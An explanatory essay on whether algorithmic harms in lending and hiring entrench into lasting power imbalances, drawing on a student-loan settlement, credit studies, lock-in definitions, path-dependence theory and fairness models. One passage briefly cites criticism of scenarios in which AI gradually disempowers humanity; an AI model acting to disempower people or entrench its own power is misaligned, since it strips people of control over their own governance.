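# Can Today's Algorithmic Harms Become Lasting Imbalances of Power?

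## What it means for an algorithmic harm to lock in

An algorithmic harm is a loss or injustice caused by an automated or AI-assisted decision, or by the use of AI in an economy or a state. Lenders, employers, hospitals, benefit offices and police forces use software to rank and sort people, and some of that software treats people unfairly. How long the damage lasts is much less clear. Some harms end when an engineer corrects the software, but others may affect people for life, and some writers fear that AI could entrench differences of power between groups so firmly that nobody could undo them. The answer matters for deciding which AI problems to work on first, a question that divides researchers who study present-day harms from those concerned mainly with the distant future.

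### One refused loan, two courses

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that used AI models to decide who got student loans and on what terms (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One model used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's college, which reflects other people's borrowing. The office alleged that, for one loan product, this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to drop the variable, and because it settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The company had used AI-based underwriting since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student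 loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), so a faulty input could have harmed applicants for years before anyone challenged it.

Suppose the variable cost one applicant a loan. If the lender drops the variable and the applicant gets the loan on a second try, the harm is a delay of some months. But the applicant might instead leave college or borrow at a higher interest rate, then earn less, miss payments and end up with a poor credit record. The next lender would then refuse a loan even if its model were fair, because the applicant's record is now worse. The applicant's children would grow up in a household with less money and less credit.

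There is evidence for each link in the second course, but its strength varies, and the best evidence concerns income. *Credit, Income, and Income Inequality* (Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, 2020) studied 61,863 loan applications that small-business owners made to one large European bank between 2002 and 2016. The bank lent to applicants whose credit score was above a cutoff and refused the rest. People just above and just below the cutoff were nearly alike, so any later difference between them probably came from the bank's decision. Five years later, the accepted applicants earned 11% more than the refused ones, and the effect was strongest among the poorest. The latest version of the study, *Credit and Entrepreneurs' Income* (Delis, Fringuellotti and colleagues), reports the same figure. However, the sample included only owners who borrowed from no other bank, and a refused applicant who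 can borrow elsewhere would presumably lose less.

Income explains less of a person's credit record than it seems to. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) joined credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans and found that gaps in credit scores open early and hardly close. The average Black–White gap is 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. The main source of the gaps is missed payments in early adulthood, often on phone and utility bills. Differences in income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of the gaps in missed payments, and where people grew up matters a good deal. The scoring formula also understates the differences in repayment it is meant to predict. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within four years. A lasting gap in scores therefore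 does not prove that a scoring model caused it, and a better formula would not by itself close it.

In *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit*, Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues (2024) linked parents' credit reports to their children's later earnings. They estimate that 10% more unused credit for parents, while a child is between 8 and 18, raises the child's earnings at 25 to 35 by 0.5–0.6%. The effect is small, and the estimate holds the family's wealth fixed. When the same economists modelled the whole expansion of American credit since the 1970s, children's earnings came to depend more on their parents' earnings, because easier bankruptcy led poor families to save less and invest less in their children. *Intergenerational Linkages in Household Credit* reports a correlation between the credit scores of parents and children, with parents who score one standard deviation higher having children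 who later score 35 points higher. None of these studies traces a single faulty algorithmic refusal of credit through to the borrower's children. It is plausible that such harm passes to children, but its total size is unknown.

### A gap in goods and a gap in power

The refused applicant suffers a distributive harm, an algorithmic harm in which money, jobs, care, liberty or other goods are divided among groups in an unfair or damaging way. Computer scientists use a near-synonym, "allocational harm", which *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. It means that a social group unfairly loses access to important opportunities or resources. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) keeps that category in a broader scheme that also includes harms to the social system as a whole, such as growing inequity and instability.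 One algorithmic system can cause both kinds of harm at once.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. By that definition, Earnest plainly had power over its applicants, as any lender does. But a structural power imbalance is a lasting difference between groups in their ability to shape the rules and decisions that govern them. Institutions hold it in place, so it does not depend on any one person's choices. Lazar similarly describes social structures as networks of roles, norms, incentives and institutions that outlast the people in them and are hard to change on purpose.

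Either gap can exist without the other. A group may be poorer than its neighbours but still able to get the rules changed, because it has votes, lawyers and a regulator willing to act for it. Another group may live comfortably and have no say at all. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "collective self-governance" for a community's capacity to decide together how to run itself, and a community could lose that capacity without anyone in it becoming poorer. In the Earnest case, applicants lost goods, but the public kept the power to make the company stop. However, the office alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. That allegation does concern power, because people who do not know why they were refused are badly placed to object.

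Some critics think the distinction shows that repairing software matters little. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, borrows three kinds of power from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: the state's power to make and enforce rules, the economic power that comes from resources, and the social power of people who organise voluntarily. Balch argues that economic power dominates the other two wherever companies build algorithms, so a fairer model doesn't remove the source of injustice. The paper analyses concepts and gives examples, but does not measure how much each kind of power matters. The Massachusetts settlement is some evidence against the stronger form of this argument, because a state office did change a company's model and how the company governs it, though the company, Earnest, still designs the model.

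### Three grades of duration

A continuing harm lasts because its original cause is still present, and it fades once someone removes that cause. An entrenched harm sustains itself for years or generations after its cause has gone. Indefinite lock-in is a state of society that, once reached, very probably lasts about as long as civilisation does. An entrenched disadvantage might last forty years, from a person's twenties to their sixties, while writers on lock-in usually have millions of years in mind.

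The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI; AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there is "notable uncertainty" about its final form until then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one of its examples.

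The definition depends on what an extremely well-informed observer could predict, and it does not require that change be impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it raises the question of who would find change impossible. Their definition easily covers rulers who could change course at any moment but never will, a case that is awkward for Ord's. A drawback is that a rash decision and a wise, settled one can count equally as lock-in. Their claims are mostly about what AGI-based institutions would make feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

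William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), uses the same definition to answer an objection to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The objection is that the effects of most actions wash out, fading until they no longer matter to the distant future. MacAskill replies that an effect does not wash out if it meets three conditions. It must be path dependent, meaning it could easily have failed to occur had history gone another way. It must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must be predictable in value, so that knowing of it should change one's estimate of how good even the very distant future will be. MacAskill concedes that there is no sharp boundary here, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

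The refused loan easily meets the condition of path dependence, since Earnest could have left the variable out. It falls far short on persistence, and nobody can say what it implies for the value of the distant future. Harms of this sort could reach that far only through something more durable than a credit file, such as an institution or a set of ruling values.

### A small model of carry-over

Simple arithmetic makes the grades easier to tell apart. Let the gap between two groups, in income for instance, change from one period to the next by the rule

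next period's gap = *r* × this period's gap + *s*

where *r* is the share of the gap that carries over by itself and *s* is what the algorithmic system adds in each period. Take a gap of 10, with *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 4. The next gap is 0.6 × 10 + 4, which is 10 again, so the gap holds steady for as long as the system runs. Remove the system and *s* drops to zero. The gap falls to 6, then to 3.6, and keeps shrinking.

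Now suppose *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 1. While the system runs, the gap is also steady at 10, because whenever *r* is below 1 the gap settles at *s* / (1 − *r*). An observer who saw only the gap could not tell the two cases apart until the system was removed. If *r* is above 1, the gap grows even without the system.

| Carry-over | Gap at removal | One period later | Two periods | Three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
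| *r* = 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| *r* = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| *r* = 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

The length of a period matters as much as *r*. With a carry-over of 0.6 and periods of one year, the gap is nearly gone within five years, so the harm is continuing but not entrenched. If each period is a generation of 25 years, more than a third of the gap remains after fifty years, and the harm is entrenched. Lock-in would be indefinite only if *r* were about 1 or more and nothing could lower it again.

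Researchers can seldom measure *r* directly from real data. Bakker and colleagues sorted young adults into fifths by their 2008 credit scores. The second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart in 2008 and 122 points apart in 2020. The later gap is 0.91 times the earlier one, but this ratio mixes the carry-over, *r*, with *s*, because whatever first produced the gap may have kept adding to it over those twelve years.

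*r* is not fixed either. Courts, elections, the press, audits, competition and protest are correction mechanisms that can detect and undo a harm, and they can lower either *s* or *r*. The Earnest settlement stopped one source of *s*, but it is less clear that it lowered *r*, since the $2.5 million went to the state and the terms the office announced concern future lending. A group that profits from a gap and has the power to write the rules can block corrections and keep *r* high. This is the most direct way for a distributive harm to become a structural imbalance.

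### What to ask of the evidence

Four questions apply to every kind of evidence on the subject.

- Does the harm outlive its cause? This is the question of how large *r* is, and over what length of time.
- Does it grow? It may do so through a feedback loop, in which a decision changes the data or the people on which later decisions depend. Such loops can also shrink a gap.
- Does it turn into power, so that those who lose goods also lose the means of getting them back?
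- Would somebody have corrected it anyway? A related matter is contingency, the degree to which the outcome would not have come about without the event in question. If human loan officers would have refused the same people, the algorithm changed little.

No method answers all four, mainly because measuring *r* means watching what happens after the cause has gone. Theories identify ways a gap could sustain itself, but not how often it does. A mathematical model can continue past the removal of the cause, but only because its author has assumed how people and institutions respond. Simulations of policing start from real crime data and still require many assumptions about how officers and residents behave. Experiments are better at establishing causes, though they are usually short; Delis and colleagues could look five years ahead only because a bank's cutoff created a natural experiment. Case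 histories concern real systems and victims, but they leave out harms that nobody discovered, and the discovered ones are probably more likely than most to have been fixed. Historians can follow an institution for centuries, but in societies that had no algorithms. Economic and political data show who holds wealth and influence now and rarely isolate what AI contributed. Arguments about advanced AI concern institutions with no close precedent, so they rest on reasoning about what is feasible and guesses about what people with that much power would choose to do.

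## Theories of path dependence and durable inequality

Whether a gap between groups persists after its cause ends depends on *r*, the share of the gap that carries over by itself from one period to the next. Economists, political scientists, sociologists and philosophers have proposed reasons why *r* might be high. Their theories variously attribute the carryover to luck, habit, cost or power.

### The Pólya urn

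Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, introduces path dependence with the Pólya urn, a device from probability theory. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. If the first ball is black instead, the same odds favour black.

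Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls. If the first ball drawn is red, the red share rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, drawing another red raises the share only to 50.05%. The share therefore changes a lot at first and then settles, and it can settle at any value. After three draws, the chances of getting zero, one, two or three reds are equal. The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. Two reds and a black can be drawn in three different orders, each with a chance of 1/12, which also makes 1/4. For any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely, so at the start a final share near 5% red is as likely as one near 50% or 95%. After a single red draw, the odds are three to one that red will end up in the majority.

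A run of early heads doesn't change later coin tosses, and the share of heads drifts back toward half. In the urn, each draw changes the odds of the next, which is why computer scientists have used it to model police patrols that go where earlier patrols recorded crime. Red's advantage is also entrenched in the strict sense, because after the first lucky draws only the advantage itself keeps it going.

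Both colours survive in this urn because the chance of drawing red only equals red's share of the balls. Stronger feedback drives one colour out. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues on urns with unbounded increasing returns. In such urns, one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, but nobody can know beforehand which colour it will be.

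### Increasing returns

In this literature, increasing returns means that each time someone chooses an option, it becomes more rewarding for the next person to choose. Arthur traced the effect to four sources. High fixed costs give people a reason to stay with what they have already paid for. Learning makes a product better or cheaper as people gain experience with it. Network effects make it more useful to each user as others join. Under adaptive expectations, people choose the option they expect to win, which makes it more likely to do so.

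In the model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In the economic historian Douglas Puffert's version, set out in *Path Dependence*, a new adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the technology that suits them or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already chosen the same technology. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, Arthur proved that one technology must eventually gain such a lead. With these numbers, it takes about 400 arrivals on average.

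A lasting distributive loss can arise without wrongdoing or inefficiency. Here, neither technology is better overall, so economists would call the outcome efficient. But everyone who prefers B now gets 2 less than an otherwise similar person who prefers A, and will keep getting less, because of the order in which some early customers happened to arrive.

Arthur's other example does involve waste. All adopters now have the same tastes, and B improves faster than A.

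| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because its return is 10 and B's is 4. That choice makes A even more attractive to the second adopter, and nobody ever adopts B, although a large population would do much better with B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that real adopters are seldom trapped in this way. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they argue that adopters who know the payoffs can foresee that B will win and choose it at once. If only B's owner knows, the owner can subsidise early customers and recover the money later. For a hundred adopters, counted in blocks of ten, B yields 1,750 in total and A 1,450, which leaves a gain of 300 from which the owner could recover the subsidy. On their account, bad lock-in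 requires that someone knows B is better but no one finds a way to profit from knowing it. Puffert replies that people usually choose between new technologies before anyone knows the payoffs. The market remedy also depends on ownership. B's owner can sell the improvement, but people whom a lending model wrongly refuses own nothing comparable that they could use to finance a better model.

### The QWERTY dispute

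The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. In David's account, the layout was still far from secure at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had only about 5,000 such machines and rival designs were on the way. Touch typing was introduced later, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards a single standard.

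David names three conditions behind this outcome: machines and skills had to match, costs fell as one system spread, and typists couldn't easily recover their investment in training. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. A lender can also change its model cheaply, while applicants can't easily repair a damaged credit record. But the lender has much less reason to adapt to its applicants than a typewriter maker had to adapt to its customers' typists.

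The evidence that QWERTY is an inferior keyboard is disputed. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis attacked that evidence in 1990. Kay (2011) notes in *Separating Myth from Probability* that the studies they preferred showed Dvorak ahead by only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Galbraith and Kay (2025) add in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that August Dvorak, then a naval officer, carried out the Navy's 1944 study. A government experiment with 20 typists in 1956 found no case for switching.

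Galbraith and Kay also deny that the layout was an accident. On the early Remington, neighbouring typebars caused trouble when they rose in quick succession. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY produces 146 such pairs of letters and Dvorak 2,358. This is good evidence that Sholes solved his problem well, but it explains less about why the layout survived once typewriters no longer had that problem. Kay had earlier taken similar searches as support for David.

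Puffert agrees with the critics that retraining typists probably wouldn't pay, even though the ergonomist Donald Norman puts QWERTY about 10% behind its rivals. But he finds their historical case incomplete because they never showed that manufacturers, rather than the independent schools in David's account, offered the early training. A laboratory test supports the critics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in 2009 for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, a laboratory market has no experienced typists or century of office equipment. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products, but better evidence that an early event can set a standard for a very long time.

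Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. The first is harmless because, although the past matters, nothing better was available. In the second, people regret the outcome but couldn't have known better when they chose. In the third, a better arrangement was known and feasible, even after counting the cost of reaching it, but people failed to adopt it. Only the third kind would be a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has found a real example.

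David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answers that the scheme classifies outcomes and leaves out the process that produces them. If everyone would gain from a change even after the costs of making it, rational people would already have made it, so by definition almost nothing counts as third-degree path dependence. The scheme also ignores the possibility that a different early choice would have avoided those costs. Feedback affects income distribution and social stratification as well as efficiency.

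This last reply matters most for algorithmic harm. Suppose a hiring system costs one group 10 and brings employers and other applicants 12. Total wealth is higher with the system, so by the critics' standard there is no error to remedy, however long the loss lasts and however unjustly it began. Their argument gives some reason to expect markets to remove waste, but hardly any to expect them to remove unfairness that increases total wealth.

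### Institutions and power

Inefficient technology can persist if the rules protect it. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by Peter Scott which found that modern wagons would have cut the relevant operating costs by about 56%. Property rights kept the old wagons in use, because the collieries owned many of them and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the coal industry and the railways.

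David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives some general reasons for such persistence. Shared experience lets people predict each other's behaviour, and an organisation's internal channels and codes, like machinery, last a long time. Pierson goes further, arguing that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. Political action is mostly collective, so people hesitate to join a cause until others do. Formal rules bind everyone, including those who dislike them. People in authority can use it to gain more. Voters also often can't tell which policies caused which outcomes.

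Pierson also argues that the forces that correct errors are weaker in politics than in markets. Competition seldom eliminates bad institutions, and investors can't buy an unfair electoral system and fix it for a profit. Politicians rarely look far beyond the next election, and designers deliberately make constitutions hard to amend. However, Pierson argues from general features of politics and doesn't measure how often lock-in occurs.

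James Mahoney, a historical sociologist, asked why institutions persist after the conditions that created them are gone. *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000) distinguishes four explanations, each of which implies a different way for an institution to end.

| Why the institution lasts | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| People find it worth its costs | Competition, or learning that something else works better |
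| It serves a wider social system | A shock that changes what the system needs |
| A powerful group supports it | Weaker elites or stronger subordinate groups |
| People think it right | A change in beliefs |

Only the row on power describes a structural imbalance. An institution sustained by power can survive even when it has been proven wasteful and is widely believed to be unjust, as long as its beneficiaries can defeat everyone else. Audits of an unfair algorithm mostly supply information, so they should work well where an organisation has made a mistake, and less well where it profits from the result and can influence its regulator.

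*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, describes how such power renews itself. It distinguishes the power that people get from laws, such as through a vote or an office, from the power they get from wealth and organisation. Both kinds shape economic rules, which then determine who becomes wealthy enough to influence the next set of rules.

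In a simplified version of the loop, each extra point of wealth for an elite brings *a* points of political advantage, and each point of advantage brings *b* points of wealth in the next period. The wealth gap is therefore multiplied by *r* = *a* × *b* each period, and the loop sustains itself only if *r* is at least 1. If *b* is 0.9, the gap shrinks when *a* is 0.8 (*r* = 0.72) and grows when *a* is 1.2 (*r* = 1.08). Limits on campaign money lower *a*, while progressive taxes and secure property rights for the poor lower *b*.

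In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson model an elite that loses formal power when a country becomes democratic and responds by spending more on lobbying, bribery or force. Economic policy may then change little despite the constitutional reform. Durable institutions can also protect the gains of weaker groups. In Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work on democracy, people who can threaten revolt only for a short time demand the vote because it will last longer than their ability to revolt.

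Kathleen Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) complicates all these accounts, because an institution can keep its form while its effects change. Imperial Germany's craft law of 1897 strengthened self-employed artisans, whom the government saw as a conservative counterweight to organised labour. Over the following decades, the training system that grew from it became central to cooperation between employers and unions. Thelen calls this process, in which an old institution is redirected to new purposes, conversion. In layering, reformers add new rules beside old ones they can't remove, and the additions gradually change how the whole institution works. An institution's age is therefore weak evidence of who benefits from it now. A law against discrimination can also stay on the books but protect fewer people as decisions move to systems its drafters didn't foresee.

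### Unequal categories

In *Durable Inequality* (1998), the sociologist Charles Tilly explains why so many lasting inequalities follow paired categories such as Black and White, male and female, or citizen and foreigner. He argues that these inequalities start largely because people who run organisations use existing boundaries between groups to solve practical problems, and that prejudice plays a fairly small part.

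In exploitation, people who control a resource profit from the work of outsiders by keeping much of the value the outsiders add. In opportunity hoarding, a network, which need not be an elite, reserves a valuable resource for its own members. One of Tilly's examples is a group of immigrants from a single Italian town who established themselves in landscape gardening in a New York suburb. These two mechanisms create unequal categories. Emulation spreads the categories as organisations copy one another's arrangements. Adaptation keeps them in place as people on both sides of the boundary build their routines, friendships and plans around it.

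Emulation has a counterpart in software. If many employers buy the same screening model, the same boundary can appear in all of them at once. Tilly's theory also implies that changing attitudes will do little while the organisational benefits remain. The theory tends to explain a boundary by its usefulness to those who profit from it, a weakness that Erik Olin Wright criticised. That usefulness doesn't by itself show how people came to draw the boundary or why they couldn't have found another solution.

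Tilly explains why inequality persists, and the philosopher Deborah Hellman asks who does wrong by prolonging it. An insurer might charge a woman more for life insurance because her partner is violent and she is therefore more likely to die early. Even if the prediction is accurate and the insurer didn't cause the violence, it is using the effect of an injustice as its reason for imposing a further cost on the victim. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman calls this compounding injustice and argues that it is a moral reason against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

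The argument applies to both false and accurate records. Past injustice can make a record false, as when police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. It can also make a record accurate but unfavourable, as when poor schooling leaves someone less qualified. Better measurement fixes only false records. The credit gaps that Bakker and colleagues measured probably come in good part from accurate but unfavourable records, since they largely reflect real missed payments.

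Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar, doubts that compounding is the main problem. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) gives more weight to the pattern of inequality that accurate predictions sustain across society than to the wrong done to each person. If Hellman is right, a lender has a reason to treat a victim of past injustice differently even when its decision would leave the wider gap unchanged. For Eidelson, the strongest objection depends on the combined effect of many such decisions, and so on the size of *r*.

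### When to expect lock-in and when to expect erosion

A modified urn shows how slowly independent decisions undo early luck. On each turn, the next colour comes from the urn as before with probability *k*, and from a fair coin toss otherwise. The probability *k* measures how much new decisions depend on old ones. The urn starts with ten balls, seven of them red, and grows to a thousand.

| Dependence on the past | Expected red share at 1,000 balls |
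|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 50.2% |
| *k* = 0.5 | 52% |
| *k* = 0.9 | 63% |
| *k* = 1 | 70% |

Whenever *k* is below 1, red's share eventually returns to half, but this can take a long time. The expected excess is roughly proportional to the urn's size raised to the power *k* − 1, so when *k* is 0.9 the urn must grow more than a hundredfold before red loses two-fifths of its excess. The early luck lasts for good only when *k* reaches 1, and if a majority attracts more than its share of new balls, the advantage grows. An imbalance that is slowly eroding can therefore look permanent to anyone who watches for only a few decades.

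The other theories explain what keeps dependence on the past high. Economists argue that people stay put when they would lose more than they would gain by changing course, or when nobody gains by changing alone. Acemoglu and Robinson add the feedback between wealth and power, which must be strong enough to replace whatever advantage the elite loses in each round. Tilly points to many organisations adopting the same boundary, so that a person shut out by one is shut out by the others too. A gap should shrink where changing course is easy, the losers can organise, and other institutions judge people afresh.

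Outside shocks can also break lock-in. David defines lock-in as entry into a region that a system can't leave without some external force, which is a much weaker condition than indefinite lock-in. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he grants that most real arrangements are disrupted more often than keyboards have been. Some of the disruption comes from the people whom an arrangement disadvantages. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises recent scenarios of AI gradually disempowering humanity because they include feedback that reinforces the trend but leave out mobilisation, conflict and resistance. This is a fair objection to any forecast that simply assumes a feedback loop will continue. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century was often short-lived.

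## Mathematical models of lending and hiring decisions over time

Mathematical models of lending and hiring can show where the carry-over *r* might come from. The predicted outcomes range from gaps that close by themselves to gaps that never close, depending mostly on a few assumed numbers.

### Low expectations that confirm themselves

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who fill a demanding, well-paid job from two groups of workers with the same abilities and training costs. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and an imperfect test result. If they expect few members of a group to have trained, they demand a better result from that group. Training then does less to improve those workers' chances of getting the job, so fewer of them train, and the employers' expectation turns out to be correct.

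One of Coate and Loury's examples uses a test with three results: pass, unclear and fail. Half of trained workers pass and the other half get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. The job is worth 80 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The employer gains 4 from each trained worker in the job and loses 10 from each untrained one.

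The employer only has to decide whether to accept workers with unclear results. If it is strict and rejects them, training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from zero to 50%. That is worth 40 to the worker, so 40% of workers train. If it is lenient and accepts them, training raises the chance from 20% to 100%, which is worth 64, so 64% train. Being lenient is profitable only when at least half of the group has trained. An employer who expects 40% to have trained is therefore strict, one who expects 64% is lenient, and both expectations turn out to be correct.

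Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Employers could hold the high expectation about one group and the low one about the other indefinitely, even after the prejudice that started it had died out. An audit that compared their expectations with the facts would find no error. An employer who became lenient alone would lose money, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. This is an exception to Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that somebody can usually profit by ending this sort of waste. A different contract might solve the problem. If workers could post a bond and forfeit it if they proved unqualified, employers could safely accept unclear results, though poorer workers might be unable to pay.

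A government could also require employers to treat equal test results equally. In the example, 64% of both groups would then train, and once employers learned this, the rule could end. But regulators seldom see everything an employer knows about a worker, so Coate and Loury instead study a quota that requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. If the disadvantaged group is less than about an eighth of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to treat the majority as before and give the job to some members of the disadvantaged group who failed the test, which weakens that group's reason to train.

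The table compares the example with a variant in which the job is worth 55 to workers and a trained worker earns the employer 7.5.

| Share of the disadvantaged group that trains | Job worth 80 | Job worth 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 40% | 27.5% |
| After one round of the quota | 38% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 37% | 37% |
| In the long run | 36% | 44% |
| Share at which employers become lenient by choice | 50% | 35% |

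When the job is worth 55, the group passes the 35% mark after two rounds. The government can then drop the quota, and training still rises to the majority's level of 44%. When the job is worth 80, the quota slightly lowers employers' already low expectation of the group, and employers become strict again as soon as it ends. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. It arises here because 71% of the majority get the job, so employers can match that rate only by accepting many people who failed the test. As a rough rule, they find that a quota will eliminate the stereotype if the test reveals little, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best conditions. They think rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable.

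*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the two outcomes in a laboratory. The economists easily reproduced the equilibrium in which the stereotype disappears. In the other condition, subjects trained more than the theory predicts and moved away from the patronising outcome. The economists attribute this to a "certainty effect". The result is a reason to doubt that quotas often backfire, although choosing to "train" in a laboratory is much easier than years of real preparation.

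### Fairness rules and later credit scores

In Coate and Loury's model, people respond to what employers expect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a more direct effect, in which a loan changes the borrower's credit score. Repayment raises the score, default lowers it, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. For a borrower who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

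*p* × (points gained by repaying) − (1 − *p*) × (points lost by defaulting)

If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the probability of repayment, *p*, is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it breaks even when *p* is 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the point at which a loan starts to raise the expected score, because a default costs the bank the sum it lent while repayment brings only interest. Under this assumption, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score.

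A rule called demographic parity, which requires a bank to lend to the same share of every group, can raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Suppose the group has 100 applicants, of whom ten have a 90% chance of repaying, thirty have a 75% chance and sixty have a 50% chance. Without the rule, the bank lends only to the safest ten, and the group's average score rises by 5.3 points. With the rule, if the group is small, the bank will choose a share close to the one it would choose for the majority alone. If that share is 40%, the bank also lends to the thirty, and the average rises by 10.9 points. At 69%, defaults among the riskiest borrowers cancel the whole gain, and at 80% the average falls by 4.1 points.

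Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires that, among applicants who would repay, the bank accept the same share of each group. Liu and colleagues show that this rule sometimes avoids a decline that demographic parity would cause, and sometimes causes one that demographic parity would avoid. If the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, the rule can even lead to fewer loans for that group than an unconstrained bank would make. Both rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the group, because it was lending too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead aim directly at raising the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of the group, at a cost of 7.5.

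These results concern a group's own scores, which can improve even as the gap widens because the majority's scores improve faster. They also cover only one round of lending. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) separates such one-step models from those that follow a population through many rounds. Only the latter can show whether a harm continues after its cause is gone. In one many-round model, published by Hu and Chen in 2018 and cited by Liu and colleagues, a parity rule that applies only to temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones.

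### Models that change the population they predict

A lender that changes its borrowers' scores also changes the data it will use to train its next model. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a framework Perdomo and colleagues set out in 2020. Let *D*(*θ*) be the population that results from using model *θ*. The model is stable if it is the best one for *D*(*θ*), because retraining on the new data will then produce the same model.

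Suppose a lender charges more to applicants it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Say the actual default rate is 5% plus half of the predicted rate. If the lender first predicts 20%, it observes 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and observes 12.5%, and its predictions continue to approach a stable point of 10%. Each retraining halves the distance from that point, so the multiplier of one half works like *r*. With a multiplier above 1, each retraining would move the prediction further away.

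At the stable point, the prediction is exactly right, but the price the lender charges because of that prediction causes half of the defaults. A model can therefore be accurate and still cause harm. In Coate and Loury's example, expectations of 40% and 64% are both stable, so employers who only updated their estimates would never move from one to the other.

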